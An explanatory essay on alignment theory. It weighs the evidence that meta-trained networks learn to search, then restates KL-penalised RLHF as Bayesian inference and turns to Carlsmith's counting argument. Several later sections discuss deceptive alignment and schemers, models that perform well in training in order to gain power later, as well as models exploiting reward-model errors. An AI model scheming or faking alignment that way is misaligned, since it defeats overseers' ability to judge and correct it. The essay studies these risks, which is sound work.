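Suppose $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$. With $N$ environments, the best choice is $x=N/2$, up to a maximum of 10. The model should do one unit of the work itself with two environments and five units with ten. With 20 or more, the whole budget should go into building a model that adapts on its own.

Meta-learning uses a very large number of environments, so it is the natural place to look for this effect. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) says that the work of Wang, Duan and their teams seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other existing research. But the paper's toy model measures optimization by how many times a process halves the set of remaining options, and a network can narrow its options without searching through them. For example, a player who tries one of two slot machines, wins, and stays with it has narrowed two options to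 one by habit. The toy model is therefore a better argument for adaptation at run time than for search. The paper says that the toy model makes many questionable assumptions. It also says that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer" and that networks are hard to interpret, so it would be difficult to tell whether a given network is one.

### Harder tasks than slot machines

Duan and colleagues also trained networks on small random worlds with ten states and five actions. Given ten short episodes in a new world, the network earned a total reward of 156 on average, against 150 for the best hand-designed algorithm. Given 100 episodes, it fell slightly behind, with 1,914 against 1,974. In another experiment, the network received images of a maze and had two tries at finding a target in it. Successful runs took 52 steps on average on the first try and 39 on the second. Occasionally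 the network started exploring again, as if it had forgotten where the target was.

In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network learned to give up immediate reward to gain information. It had five pulls on eleven machines. One of the first ten machines paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the size of its payout revealed which machine paid 5. A random pull among the first ten is worth 1.4 on average and the eleventh machine only 0.55, yet the network learned to pull the eleventh once and then the best machine four times. The informative machine was always the same one, so the fixed rule "pull the eleventh, then pull the one it points to" would produce the same behavior, even though it looks like planning.

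Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain works similarly. On their theory, the chemical messenger dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, which then learns quickly through its activity alone. They supported this with simulations of experiments on people and animals. In one, the chance of a payout was steady and then began to fluctuate. With its weights frozen, the network learned faster from each result during the unstable periods, as human players did. Its effective learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than 0.00005, the learning rate used to train its weights. About 37% of its units tracked how unstable the payouts were.

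This is good evidence that the fast learning differs from the slow learning that produced it. It gives no direct sign of search.

### The two-step test

One experiment, in both the 2016 and the 2018 paper, does bear on search. It uses the two-step task, which neuroscientists designed to distinguish model-free from model-based learners. A model-free learner stores how well each action has worked so far, while a model-based learner looks ahead before choosing, using an internal model of what each action leads to.

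In the 2016 version, the player picks one of two actions and lands in one of two places, which we can call rooms. Action 1 leads to room A 75% of the time and to room B otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. In each episode, one room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the player doesn't know which is which.

Suppose a player chooses action 1, lands in room B, which is the less likely result of that action, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner repeats action 1 because it was just rewarded. A player who looks ahead infers that room B is now 90% likely to be the better room and knows that action 2 leads there more often. The chance of a reward is 66% with action 2 and 34% with action 1, so this player switches to action 2. The frozen networks showed this second pattern, although a model-free algorithm had trained them.

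But a network can make the same choices without looking ahead. It can keep a single counter that starts at zero, goes up by 1 after a reward in room B or a failure in room A, and goes down by 1 after a reward in A or a failure in B. It chooses action 2 when the counter is positive and action 1 when it is negative. Each result changes the odds that B is the better room by a factor of nine, up or down, so the counter holds all the relevant information from the past. Both rooms are equally informative, so exploring gains nothing. The rule therefore matches an ideal planner's choices in this version of the task. Training has fixed the link between "B is better" and action 2, so the network never has to predict what an action might lead to.

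Wang and colleagues saw this problem in 2016. They cite *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), which used simulations to show that model-free strategies can look like model-based ones under some conditions, and say they suspect their own network works like that. In 2018, Wang and colleagues compared the network's choices with results from several trials back and found the same pattern as in rats. They say this pattern rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism in the rats. It would rule out a player that reacts only to the last trial, but our counter also remembers earlier trials.

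They also found that the network's reward prediction errors (the differences between predicted and actual reward) closely matched those of a model-based algorithm, with an $r^2$ of 0.89, and were unrelated to those of a model-free one. These errors are more informative than choices alone. But a network that has inferred which room is better will also predict more reward there, so a counter could produce similar errors.

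Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained similar networks and compared their choice probabilities with those of several families of model. The model-based family and a "latent-state" family, which infers the hidden condition of the task much as our counter does, fit best overall. Trial by trial, only the latent-state model was consistent with the networks' probabilities. The networks' internal activity also moved closer to the latent-state pattern the longer they trained. On this evidence, the networks in the experiment that looked most like search were probably not searching.

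### The dispute of 2020

In 2020 Adam Scholl summarized the 2018 work and an interview with Matthew Botvinick, one of its authors, on an online forum for alignment researchers. Scholl reported that learning algorithms had emerged spontaneously inside trained networks. He called this a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization and took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it. Some readers agreed, and one concluded that mesa-optimization was likely and hard to avoid.

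The word "spontaneously" already overstated how unplanned the inner procedure was. Nobody had programmed it, but Duan and colleagues chose their training setup to encourage one. In 2016, Wang and colleagues likewise described their aim as getting a network to implement its own learning procedure.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that the result was a consequence of basic reinforcement learning theory. The argument has four steps:

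1. In a slot-machine task, the best strategy has to keep track of past payouts and base its choices on them.
2. Reinforcement learning on a simple problem tends to find a strategy close to the best one.
3. Anyone who accepts the first two steps should have expected a network whose choices depend on past payouts.
4. Seeing what we already expected is no reason to become more worried about mesa-optimization.

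We can check the first step with a game of two pulls on two machines whose payout probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A player who ignores the first result wins each pull half the time, for an average total of 1. The best strategy is to stay after a win and switch after a loss. After a win, the same machine pays with probability 2/3, and after a loss, the untried machine pays with probability 1/2. The second pull is therefore worth 7/12 on average, which raises the total to about 1.08. The player only has to remember whether the first pull won. Longer games need more memory because optimal play, like optimal prediction, requires conditioning on past data.

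The second step is less certain, and Shah noted that it came with caveats. In Duan and colleagues' maze experiment, performance varied greatly between runs that started from different random weights. Wang and colleagues trained networks on a task in which one of two unfamiliar images always earned a reward. Even with their best training settings, only 26% of the runs with a simpler network and 43% of those with a larger one reached top performance. The experiments showed that the training methods of 2016 could find such strategies, but not much about how the strategies work inside the network.

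If a trained network would probably adapt to its payouts whether or not it searches internally, then seeing it adapt is only weak evidence that it searches, however striking the adaptation looks. Suppose we give a 10% chance to the hypothesis that the network searches, and that it would adapt with probability 0.99 if it does and 0.9 if it doesn't. Seeing it adapt should then raise our 10% to about 11%.

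Shah therefore argued that if "mesa-optimization" means that the weights encode a search algorithm, the experiments provide almost no evidence about it. If it means that a trained system keeps learning without weight changes, then any intelligent system trained this way would have to do it, and a slot-machine experiment is not needed to establish that. Shah accepted that the network had learned a learning algorithm but objected to treating that as new information about risk.

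One of Scholl's replies was to ask why the researchers, most of whom had published in machine learning before, treated the result as a discovery if it was so obvious. Shah conceded that this counted against the claim that any specialist would find it obvious, but pointed out that Duan and colleagues had presented their result as a method that works, not as a surprise. In any case, what the researchers expected does not change what their data show.

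Scholl also cited the two-step test, which sounded like a description of search. This was the right kind of reply, because it offered a result that a planner would produce and a simple learner would not. But as the counter shows, some learners that don't plan can also produce it.

In another reply, Scholl found it hard to imagine how a network could find its way out of a maze quickly and reliably without searching. An agent that walks down corridors until it sees the target is searching the maze, but Hubinger and colleagues use "search" to mean a search through possible plans inside the agent. An agent could search the maze by following a rule such as "take the corridor you haven't tried", without searching through plans. Scholl joked about having become a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search everywhere. Shah answered that on such a view every generally intelligent system is a mesa-optimizer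 by definition, so no experiment could test whether one is.

Scholl argued that if Wang and colleagues are right about the prefrontal cortex, and if the prefrontal cortex performs search, then larger networks trained in the same way may also learn to search. This is a reasonable hypothesis about future systems, but its support would have to come from neuroscience, because the simulated network gives no good evidence of search.

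Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 definition, agreed with Shah on the main point. He thought the result was not new and was not evidence about the models' internal structure, so it wasn't really evidence about mesa-optimization. Scholl wondered how this fit with the 2019 remark that such research was the closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible, because the remark compared this research with other work of the time, and research can be the closest to producing mesa-optimizers without having produced any.

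### Rain, thermostats and searchers

Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, asked where ordinary prediction ends and a learned learning algorithm begins. A system that forecasts weather in a place where rain always lasts exactly two days learns to predict a second rainy day after the first, and nobody would call that an inner learner. If rainy spells vary in length, the system can learn that rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely. If each further day of rain also raises the chance of another, the system gets better at predicting rain as it sees more rainy days, even with its weights frozen, and this looks like learning from examples. If the patterns themselves drift, so that rain and sun sometimes alternate, sometimes come in long runs and sometimes repeat in cycles, a system that predicts all this well must adapt to a wide range of situations and begins to resemble a general learning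 algorithm.

No new agent appears at any point in this series. Demski suggested that at some level of complexity, training might find a general way of adapting more easily than a long list of special cases, and that "learner within a learner" would be a good description only from that point. He considered the boundary fuzzy and had no view on which side of it the experiments fell. He thought they provided only a little evidence, but working through the series made him expect inner alignment problems to be more common, because he saw no reason why future systems wouldn't move further along it.

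Demski distinguished two kinds of optimization. Selection means looking through many possibilities and picking one, as a chess program does when it compares moves before making any of them. Control means steering toward a result as events unfold, with no chance to try the alternatives first. Thermostats and guided missiles are controllers. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers selection. A network that plays slot machines by raising its estimate of a machine after each win and pulling the one with the higher estimate is closer to a controller.

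Demski regarded systems that search as the most worrying, since they could model the world, including their own training, and make elaborate plans. He didn't think this made controllers safe. Unlike a thermostat, which can't adapt to a new kind of building, a learned reinforcement learner might adapt to a new kind of task. Another participant said the distinction may matter less in practice, because a good enough controller can approximate the results of a search.

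Much of the disagreement disappears once we say which definition we are using:

| What "optimizer" means | Is the slot-machine network one? | What the experiments add |
|---|---|---|
| Its behavior tends to raise some score | Yes, but so is a bottle cap | Nothing |
| It improves with experience while its weights are frozen | Yes | A demonstration that training can find such a strategy |
| It searches for options that score well on an internal objective | Unknown | Almost nothing |

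The source result is that a frozen network adapts its play to new tasks and does nearly as well as good hand-designed algorithms. The problem comes from the dictionary entry "an inner loop is a mesa-optimizer". This entry is a harmless convention under the second definition, but under the third it adds the factual hypothesis that the network searches internally. The concern about inner alignment depends on the third definition, and the evidence supports only the second.

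### Looking for search inside a network

Removing the shortcut can make a behavioral experiment more informative. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a version of the two-step task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, action 1 leads mostly to room B, and our counter keeps choosing the wrong action, while a player who looks ahead with an up-to-date model of the transitions adjusts. Rules that tie a room directly to an action therefore fail. A network could still learn a more complicated rule that also tracks the swaps, so at some point we have to examine the network's internals.

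The most direct evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose recurrent layers run three times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

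The researchers trained linear probes on the agent's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed a map of the agent's intended route, often well before the agent carried it out.

A probe can pick up information that a network doesn't use, as the earlier experiments with untrained networks suggest. So Bush and colleagues also altered the activity along the directions that the probes had found, to make the agent represent a different route. The agent often followed the new route, even where its usual one was shorter. They also saw the agent form plans by extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and change them when they turned out not to work. The researchers compare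 this to a parallel bidirectional search. The plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time to compute.

This is the kind of evidence the 2020 dispute lacked. It shows that training without a built-in planner can produce a process that builds and revises plans, and that those plans affect what the agent does. It is weaker evidence for the final part of the definition, the explicitly represented objective. The probes found routes, but a network could improve its routes through local rules about boxes and walls, without scoring whole plans.

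Neuroscientists have studied planning in meta-trained networks too. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024) describes a network that can simulate a sequence of its own future actions before it moves, and that learns when doing so is worthwhile. The network clearly looks ahead, but its designers supplied the means to run simulations, so it is better evidence about how a network learns to use a planner than about whether a planner can emerge from training.

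*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) compares a meta-trained agent with people who judged offers by mentally moving around a loop of nine objects. A points rule set the value of each object along the way. Recordings of the people's brain activity showed them going through the loop step by step, and the agent reproduced these dynamics. Such a step-by-step simulation is again closer to search than anything in the slot-machine results, although adding up the value of a single path is not the same as comparing alternative plans.

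### From search to a wrong goal

Suppose the Sokoban agent searches. It plans how to put boxes on targets, which is what its training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its objective also agrees with the base objective in new situations, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on the training data. Both kinds are mesa-optimizers, so we can't determine which kind the agent is just by finding that it searches.

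To find out, we need situations in which pursuing the two objectives would require different actions. In Sokoban, we might move the reward to squares that look different from the old targets. If the agent still planned routes to squares that look like the old targets, that would show that its plans depend on what a target looks like. We would still have to decide whether the agent has a misaligned goal or reasonably failed to guess a rule that nobody had shown it. Reading plans from the agent's internal activity would show us its intended destination before it acts, but we would still need the test, because an agent that has seen only ordinary levels has had no reason to distinguish targets from squares that look like them.

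In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because it expects to pursue another goal later. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this also requires the model to care about what happens after the next change to its weights, know that training is selecting it, and expect that selection to end. The slot-machine network's inputs contained no description of training, and the experimenters reset its internal activity before each new episode.

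The absence of search doesn't show that a system is safe, either. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search is enough for a system to have coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. During the dispute, Shah complained that the forum treated mesa-optimizers as separate from the broader problem of systems whose abilities carry over to new situations while their objectives don't. Hubinger and colleagues' maze example fits that broader problem. An agent that turns toward the nearest red thing and walks around any wall in its way will walk past every blue door it meets, and it can do this without comparing plans.

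## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty restated as Bayesian inference

Most chatbots begin as models that predict text, which developers then train to give useful answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then fine-tune the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a KL penalty, a term that grows as the tuned model's output distribution moves away from the original model's. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this penalty turns fine-tuning into Bayesian inference with the original model as the prior, and is therefore more than a practical fix.

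### The best policy under the penalty

For a given prompt, let the policy $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the tuned model writes the text $x$, let $\pi_0(x)$ be the original model's probability, and let $r(x)$ be the reward. Without a penalty, the training objective is to maximize the average reward, $\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)$. If one text has the highest reward, the best policy gives that text probability 1, because moving probability to it from any other text raises the average. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly and training had explored every possible text.

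With a penalty of strength $\beta > 0$, training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

To find the best policy, define a new distribution by multiplying the original one by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

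Taking logarithms gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\log Z$. When we substitute this into $J$, the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. As in the log-loss theorem, it is lowest only when the two match, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. According to *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), the proof is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, an established way of approximating posteriors.

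### A training setting as a strength of evidence

Suppose someone asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together. The original model answers "yes" half the time, "no" 40% of the time and "ask a pharmacist" 10% of the time. Raters like the cautious answer, so the rewards are 0, 0 and $\ln 10$, which is about 2.3. The best policy depends on $\beta$:

| Policy | "Yes" | "No" | "Ask a pharmacist" |
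|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 2$ | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

At $\beta = 1$, the reward multiplies the third answer's weight by 10, as a Bayesian would after seeing evidence ten times as probable under the third hypothesis as under the other two. If an engineer lowers $\beta$ to 0.5, the factor of 10 applies twice, for a total of 100. This counts the same evidence twice, whereas a Bayesian would need a second, independent observation to justify the extra factor of 10.

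In practice, $\beta$ can be far smaller. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes $\beta = 0.001$ as common. At that value, the reward counts a thousand times. If the original model is equally likely to produce two texts and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the optimal policy produces the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as often.

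### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. In Korbak and colleagues' appendix, the evidence is that a yes-or-no "optimality variable" is yes. For text $x$, this has probability $e^{r(x)}$ when $\beta = 1$. Because a probability can't exceed 1, they require rewards to be zero or negative.

Our example breaks this rule, since $e^{\ln 10} = 10$. We can repair it by subtracting $\ln 10$ from every reward, which makes the likelihoods 0.1, 0.1 and 1 and leaves the best policy unchanged. But subtracting $\ln 20$ works equally well and gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5. The best policy determines only the ratios between likelihoods, much as the ridge penalty determined only the ratio of two variances.

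In some cases the reward represents real evidence, as in Korbak and colleagues' example, where it is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy is exactly the original model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy weights each text by the square of its probability of being inoffensive, as if two independent judges had both found it inoffensive.

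For an arbitrary reward, calling $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ a likelihood is close to a definitional extension, because it only names a quantity already in the formula. This doesn't make the reward evidence about the world. The hypotheses are texts the model might write, and the "update" shifts probability toward the ones raters like. In the medicine example, the ratio of "yes" to "no" is 5 to 4 at every $\beta$, so the tuning provides no information about whether the combination is safe. The formula would work the same way if raters rewarded a false but flattering answer.

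Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. People also disagree about what deserves a reward. In two RLHF projects the paper cites, annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

### What the restatement clarifies

The formula shows how the penalty prevents collapse. As long as $\beta$ is above zero, every text the original model might write keeps some probability. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the evidence becomes infinitely strong and all the probability moves to the texts with the highest reward.

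The Bayesian restatement also separates the target $\pi^*$ from the method of reaching it. Korbak and colleagues compare this to the split between modeling and inference in statistics. If a tuned model behaves badly, we can ask whether $\pi^*$ was the wrong target or whether training approximated it poorly. The two problems need different fixes. This is a gain in Hunt's sense because it changes what we need to know.

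Other methods can have the same target. One leaves the original model unchanged and filters its answers. In our example with $\beta = 1$, we would keep every "ask a pharmacist" and a random tenth of the other answers, and make the model try again whenever we discard one. We would keep 19% of the answers on average. Of those, 26% would be "yes", 21% "no" and 53% "ask a pharmacist", which are exactly the best policy's probabilities. *Agentic Monte Carlo* uses the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for "black-box" agents. Another method, Generative Distributional Control, trains the model but minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over texts from the target instead of texts from the model.

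The formula doesn't determine what happens inside a tuned model. The filter and an unchanged language model together produce $\pi^*$ exactly, although neither has updated a belief. So even if training reaches the target perfectly, "the tuned model believes the cautious answer" and "the tuned model simulates a cautious adviser" are added claims.

Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They argue that maximizing reward without the divergence term ruins a model, while minimizing divergence without reinforcement learning works well. This is good evidence that the penalty is important. But each description can be derived from the other, so the identity can't show that either is the right one.

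Whether collapse is a fault also depends on what the model is for. We may want a system that makes decisions to choose the best action every time. If we want ten different drafts, we could reward variety directly. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty even when we need only one answer, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

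### What reinforcement learning as inference loses

The KL result is part of a broader framework called control as inference, which treats choosing actions as inferring which actions a successful agent would have taken. Language models that write a text on their own fit this framework easily because the policy chooses every word. The match between inference and reinforcement learning is less exact when chance or another party decides part of the outcome. According to *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023), the usual version of the framework is equivalent to a standard form of reinforcement learning when the environment is deterministic.

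A small gamble shows what can go wrong otherwise. One action always earns 1, while the other earns 3 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.3. The original policy picks each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. If we maximize average reward minus the KL penalty, the best policy gambles 33% of the time. If we instead weight whole outcomes by $e^r$ and infer which action led to them, the gamble gets a weight of $0.1e^3 + 0.9 \approx 2.91$ against $e \approx 2.72$, or 52%. Conditioning on success makes lucky outcomes more probable, but a policy can choose only the action, not its outcome. Similarly, a language model that queries a search engine or talks with a person doesn't write the replies.

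*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) raises a different problem. It argues that the popular framework ignores what the agent doesn't know about its environment, and so gives the agent no reason to find out.

In the simplest example, a player chooses repeatedly among $N$ actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal odds, and the player doesn't know which. The rest give slightly less than 1. The sensible plan is to try the second action once. Compared with always choosing the best action, this loses nothing if the reward is 2 and loses 3 if it is −2, for an average loss of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is best, loses 2 on average.

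Soft Q-learning, an algorithm from the inference framework, picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward. The second action's estimated reward is 0, the average of its possible rewards, 2 and −2. With 100 actions and no further scaling, the algorithm tries the second action about once in 270 turns, although that action has a 50% chance of being the best. Adding more mediocre actions makes the algorithm take longer to try it, so the average loss grows with $N$.

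The framework calls these choice probabilities a posterior, which falsely suggests that they give the probability that an action is optimal given the data. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the two have no general relation.

O'Donoghue and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called K-learning, keeps most of the framework. It adds a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried, and it loses at most 2.2 in the same example. *EUBRL* (2025) takes a related approach and adds a hidden variable for whether the agent is uncertain, so that the agent explores more where it knows less. O'Donoghue and colleagues also acknowledge that the original framework has produced algorithms that work very well when exploration isn't the bottleneck.

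The formula for $\pi^*$ takes the reward of every text as given, so it doesn't explain how training will find a good text that the original model almost never writes.

### Whether training keeps the original model's variety

We can test how close real training gets to $\pi^*$ by looking at variety. Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for another gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(x_1)}{\pi_0(x_2)}\; e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/\beta}.$$

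If the rewards differ, a small $\beta$ makes the best policy very narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the collapse in tuned models results from solving the stated problem correctly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents collapse because every output keeps a nonzero probability. Both start from correct mathematics, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. In the medicine example with $\beta = 0.1$, "yes" and "no" together have a probability below one in a billion.

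If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the two texts keep their original ratio at every $\beta$. This is common in training on mathematics and code, where a program checks each answer and gives every correct one the same reward. The best policy should then have as much variety among its correct answers as the original model.

In practice it often has less. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. Unless the original model almost never answered 2, these runs finished far from $\pi^*$, so the title's "designed to mode collapse" doesn't fully explain them.

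Their fix changes the target by raising the reward of each good answer just enough to cancel differences in the probabilities the original model gives them. If the original model writes two good answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the second gets an extra reward of $\beta\ln 4$, which multiplies its weight by 4. With this change, many runs on the number task gave both answers almost equally often. There was less to fix on creative questions, where the original model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of answer on average and two standard algorithms reduced this only to 3.96 and 3.88, well within the margin of error. Two versions of the fix gave 4.14 and 4.62.

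d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built tasks with several correct solutions and a program that identifies which one a model has found. They measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ. After reinforcement learning, this chance was lower in 14 of 15 comparisons for Qwen2.5-3B. On Python problems, the number that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

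They attribute this to feedback during training. A solution that is slightly more common at first appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often and it becomes more common still. Rare solutions eventually stop appearing in the samples, so training can no longer reinforce them.

In experiments with a smaller model, stronger KL penalties preserved more variety but usually reduced the number of problems solved. The formula predicts that, with equal rewards, variety among correct answers shouldn't depend on the penalty strength $\beta$. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites work by Gai and colleagues in which penalized training amplified the original model's imbalance among correct answers. In both cases, training departed from the Bayesian target.

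The penalty's benefit also depends on the original model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps declining without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers accuracy in training. Accuracy drops most when the original model gives a valid step a low probability, because the penalty limits how far training can raise that probability.

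A similar distance from the original model also doesn't guarantee similarly varied outputs. In *ReCo* (2026), two training methods ended with KL values on a similar scale, but the entropy of the outputs, a measure of their spread, was 0.041 with one and 0.164 with the other. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which tests rewarding a model for its own certainty, a KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse but didn't prevent it. This is a hard test for the penalty because these rewards directly favor narrow outputs.

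Reinforcement learning isn't always the main cause of lost variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the language model Olmo 3 through each stage of training. One version lost 62% of its variety in meaning when it learned to imitate written examples, and another lost 38%. The reinforcement learning stage then changed variety by only 4 or 5 percentage points, upward in the first version and downward in the second, even though that stage had no KL penalty. Models that went straight from the original model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. A chatbot's lack of variety is therefore weak evidence about the KL penalty unless we know how its developers trained it at every stage.

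### Which condition has training imposed?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make the most ambitious use of the result in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They consider using language models as predictors and getting useful work from them by choosing what to condition on. A prompt is one way to impose a condition, and RLHF might be another. Their RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that fine-tuning produces a predictor that applies some condition to the original distribution, rather than, for example, an agent that pursues reward. They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

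They write that if Korbak and colleagues' result holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. This adds a claim about mechanism, but the result is about outputs. A deceptive agent that had worked out which outputs training favors could produce the same ones. Such an agent is dangerous because it may act differently on prompts outside training, where the penalty isn't applied.

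Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe two ways fine-tuning could turn a predictor into an agent. Training might keep the part of the model that predicts how a helpful agent pursues its goals and discard the rest, so that this part starts choosing the model's outputs. Or the right condition might be so complicated that a deceptive agent with a simple goal is easier to represent. They suggest a KL penalty or extra text prediction as a defense, since both push the model to remain a good general predictor. This is a reasonable hypothesis about training, but the formula provides no evidence for it.

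They carefully distinguish the ideal from practice. They cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty brought no more true reward than stopping training at the same KL distance. They infer that how the KL distance is limited may not matter much, but note that the formal result doesn't cover early stopping. They also correctly describe collapse onto one of several equally good outputs as a departure from the ideal. GX-Chen and colleagues later showed that when outputs have different rewards, collapse can be part of the ideal.

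A reader of *Interactions with other approaches*, the online version of the chapter, asked whether typical KL penalties are too weak for a faithful Bayesian update, so that training acts more like an update on a dataset in which every example appears 50 times. Our example supports the worry that the penalties are too weak.

Even if the hypothesis is true, we have to find out which condition training has imposed. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat a reward of 1 when a cat is in the camera frame and 0 otherwise as conditioning on a cat. With a KL penalty, the equivalence is exact only in the limit of small $\beta$. If cats appear in 10% of the original model's outputs, they appear in 23% of the best policy's at $\beta = 1$ and in more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. A reward for beautiful images is harder to interpret, because it could correspond to beauty in general or to whatever one rater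 finds beautiful. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues recommend using the logarithm of a human probability estimate as the reward where possible, or at least a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update.

A reward for helpfulness has the same ambiguity, with higher stakes. Training might condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI" or equally on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The Bayesian formula makes the difficulty precise if we assume that the original model is a mixture of sources. Suppose 9% of its text comes from a helpful AI and 1% from a pretender, and that both would write the same answers to every training prompt. Each answer earns the same reward whichever of them wrote it, so the odds between them stay at 9 to 1 for every $\beta$. Raters would need a prompt that the two answer differently to change those odds.

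## Gradient training restated as drawing a model from a prior

The starting odds of 9 to 1 between a helpful AI and a pretender were an assumption. The best-known attempt to estimate such odds counts the reasons a model could have for behaving well. On this argument, a model could have many more reasons to pretend than to be sincere, so we should expect training to produce a pretender.

### The counting argument for scheming

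Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "schemer" for a deceptively aligned model that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. His example is a model that earns reward by collecting gold coins during an episode. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It could value the coins, something that nearly always comes with the coins, or the reward itself.
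2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. A model that wants paperclips or staples over all time has a reason to collect coins for now, provided that scheming really is a good way to gain power.
3. In this sense, there are "more" schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step. That step makes sense if training is equally likely to produce each individual model that earns high reward, but schemers differ from other models in ways that could affect whether training produces them. Suppose we are guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. If we don't know what he prefers, we may be inclined to spread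 our probability over cuisines instead of restaurants.

A counting argument can also leave out how strongly training selects among goals. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories still build cars. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

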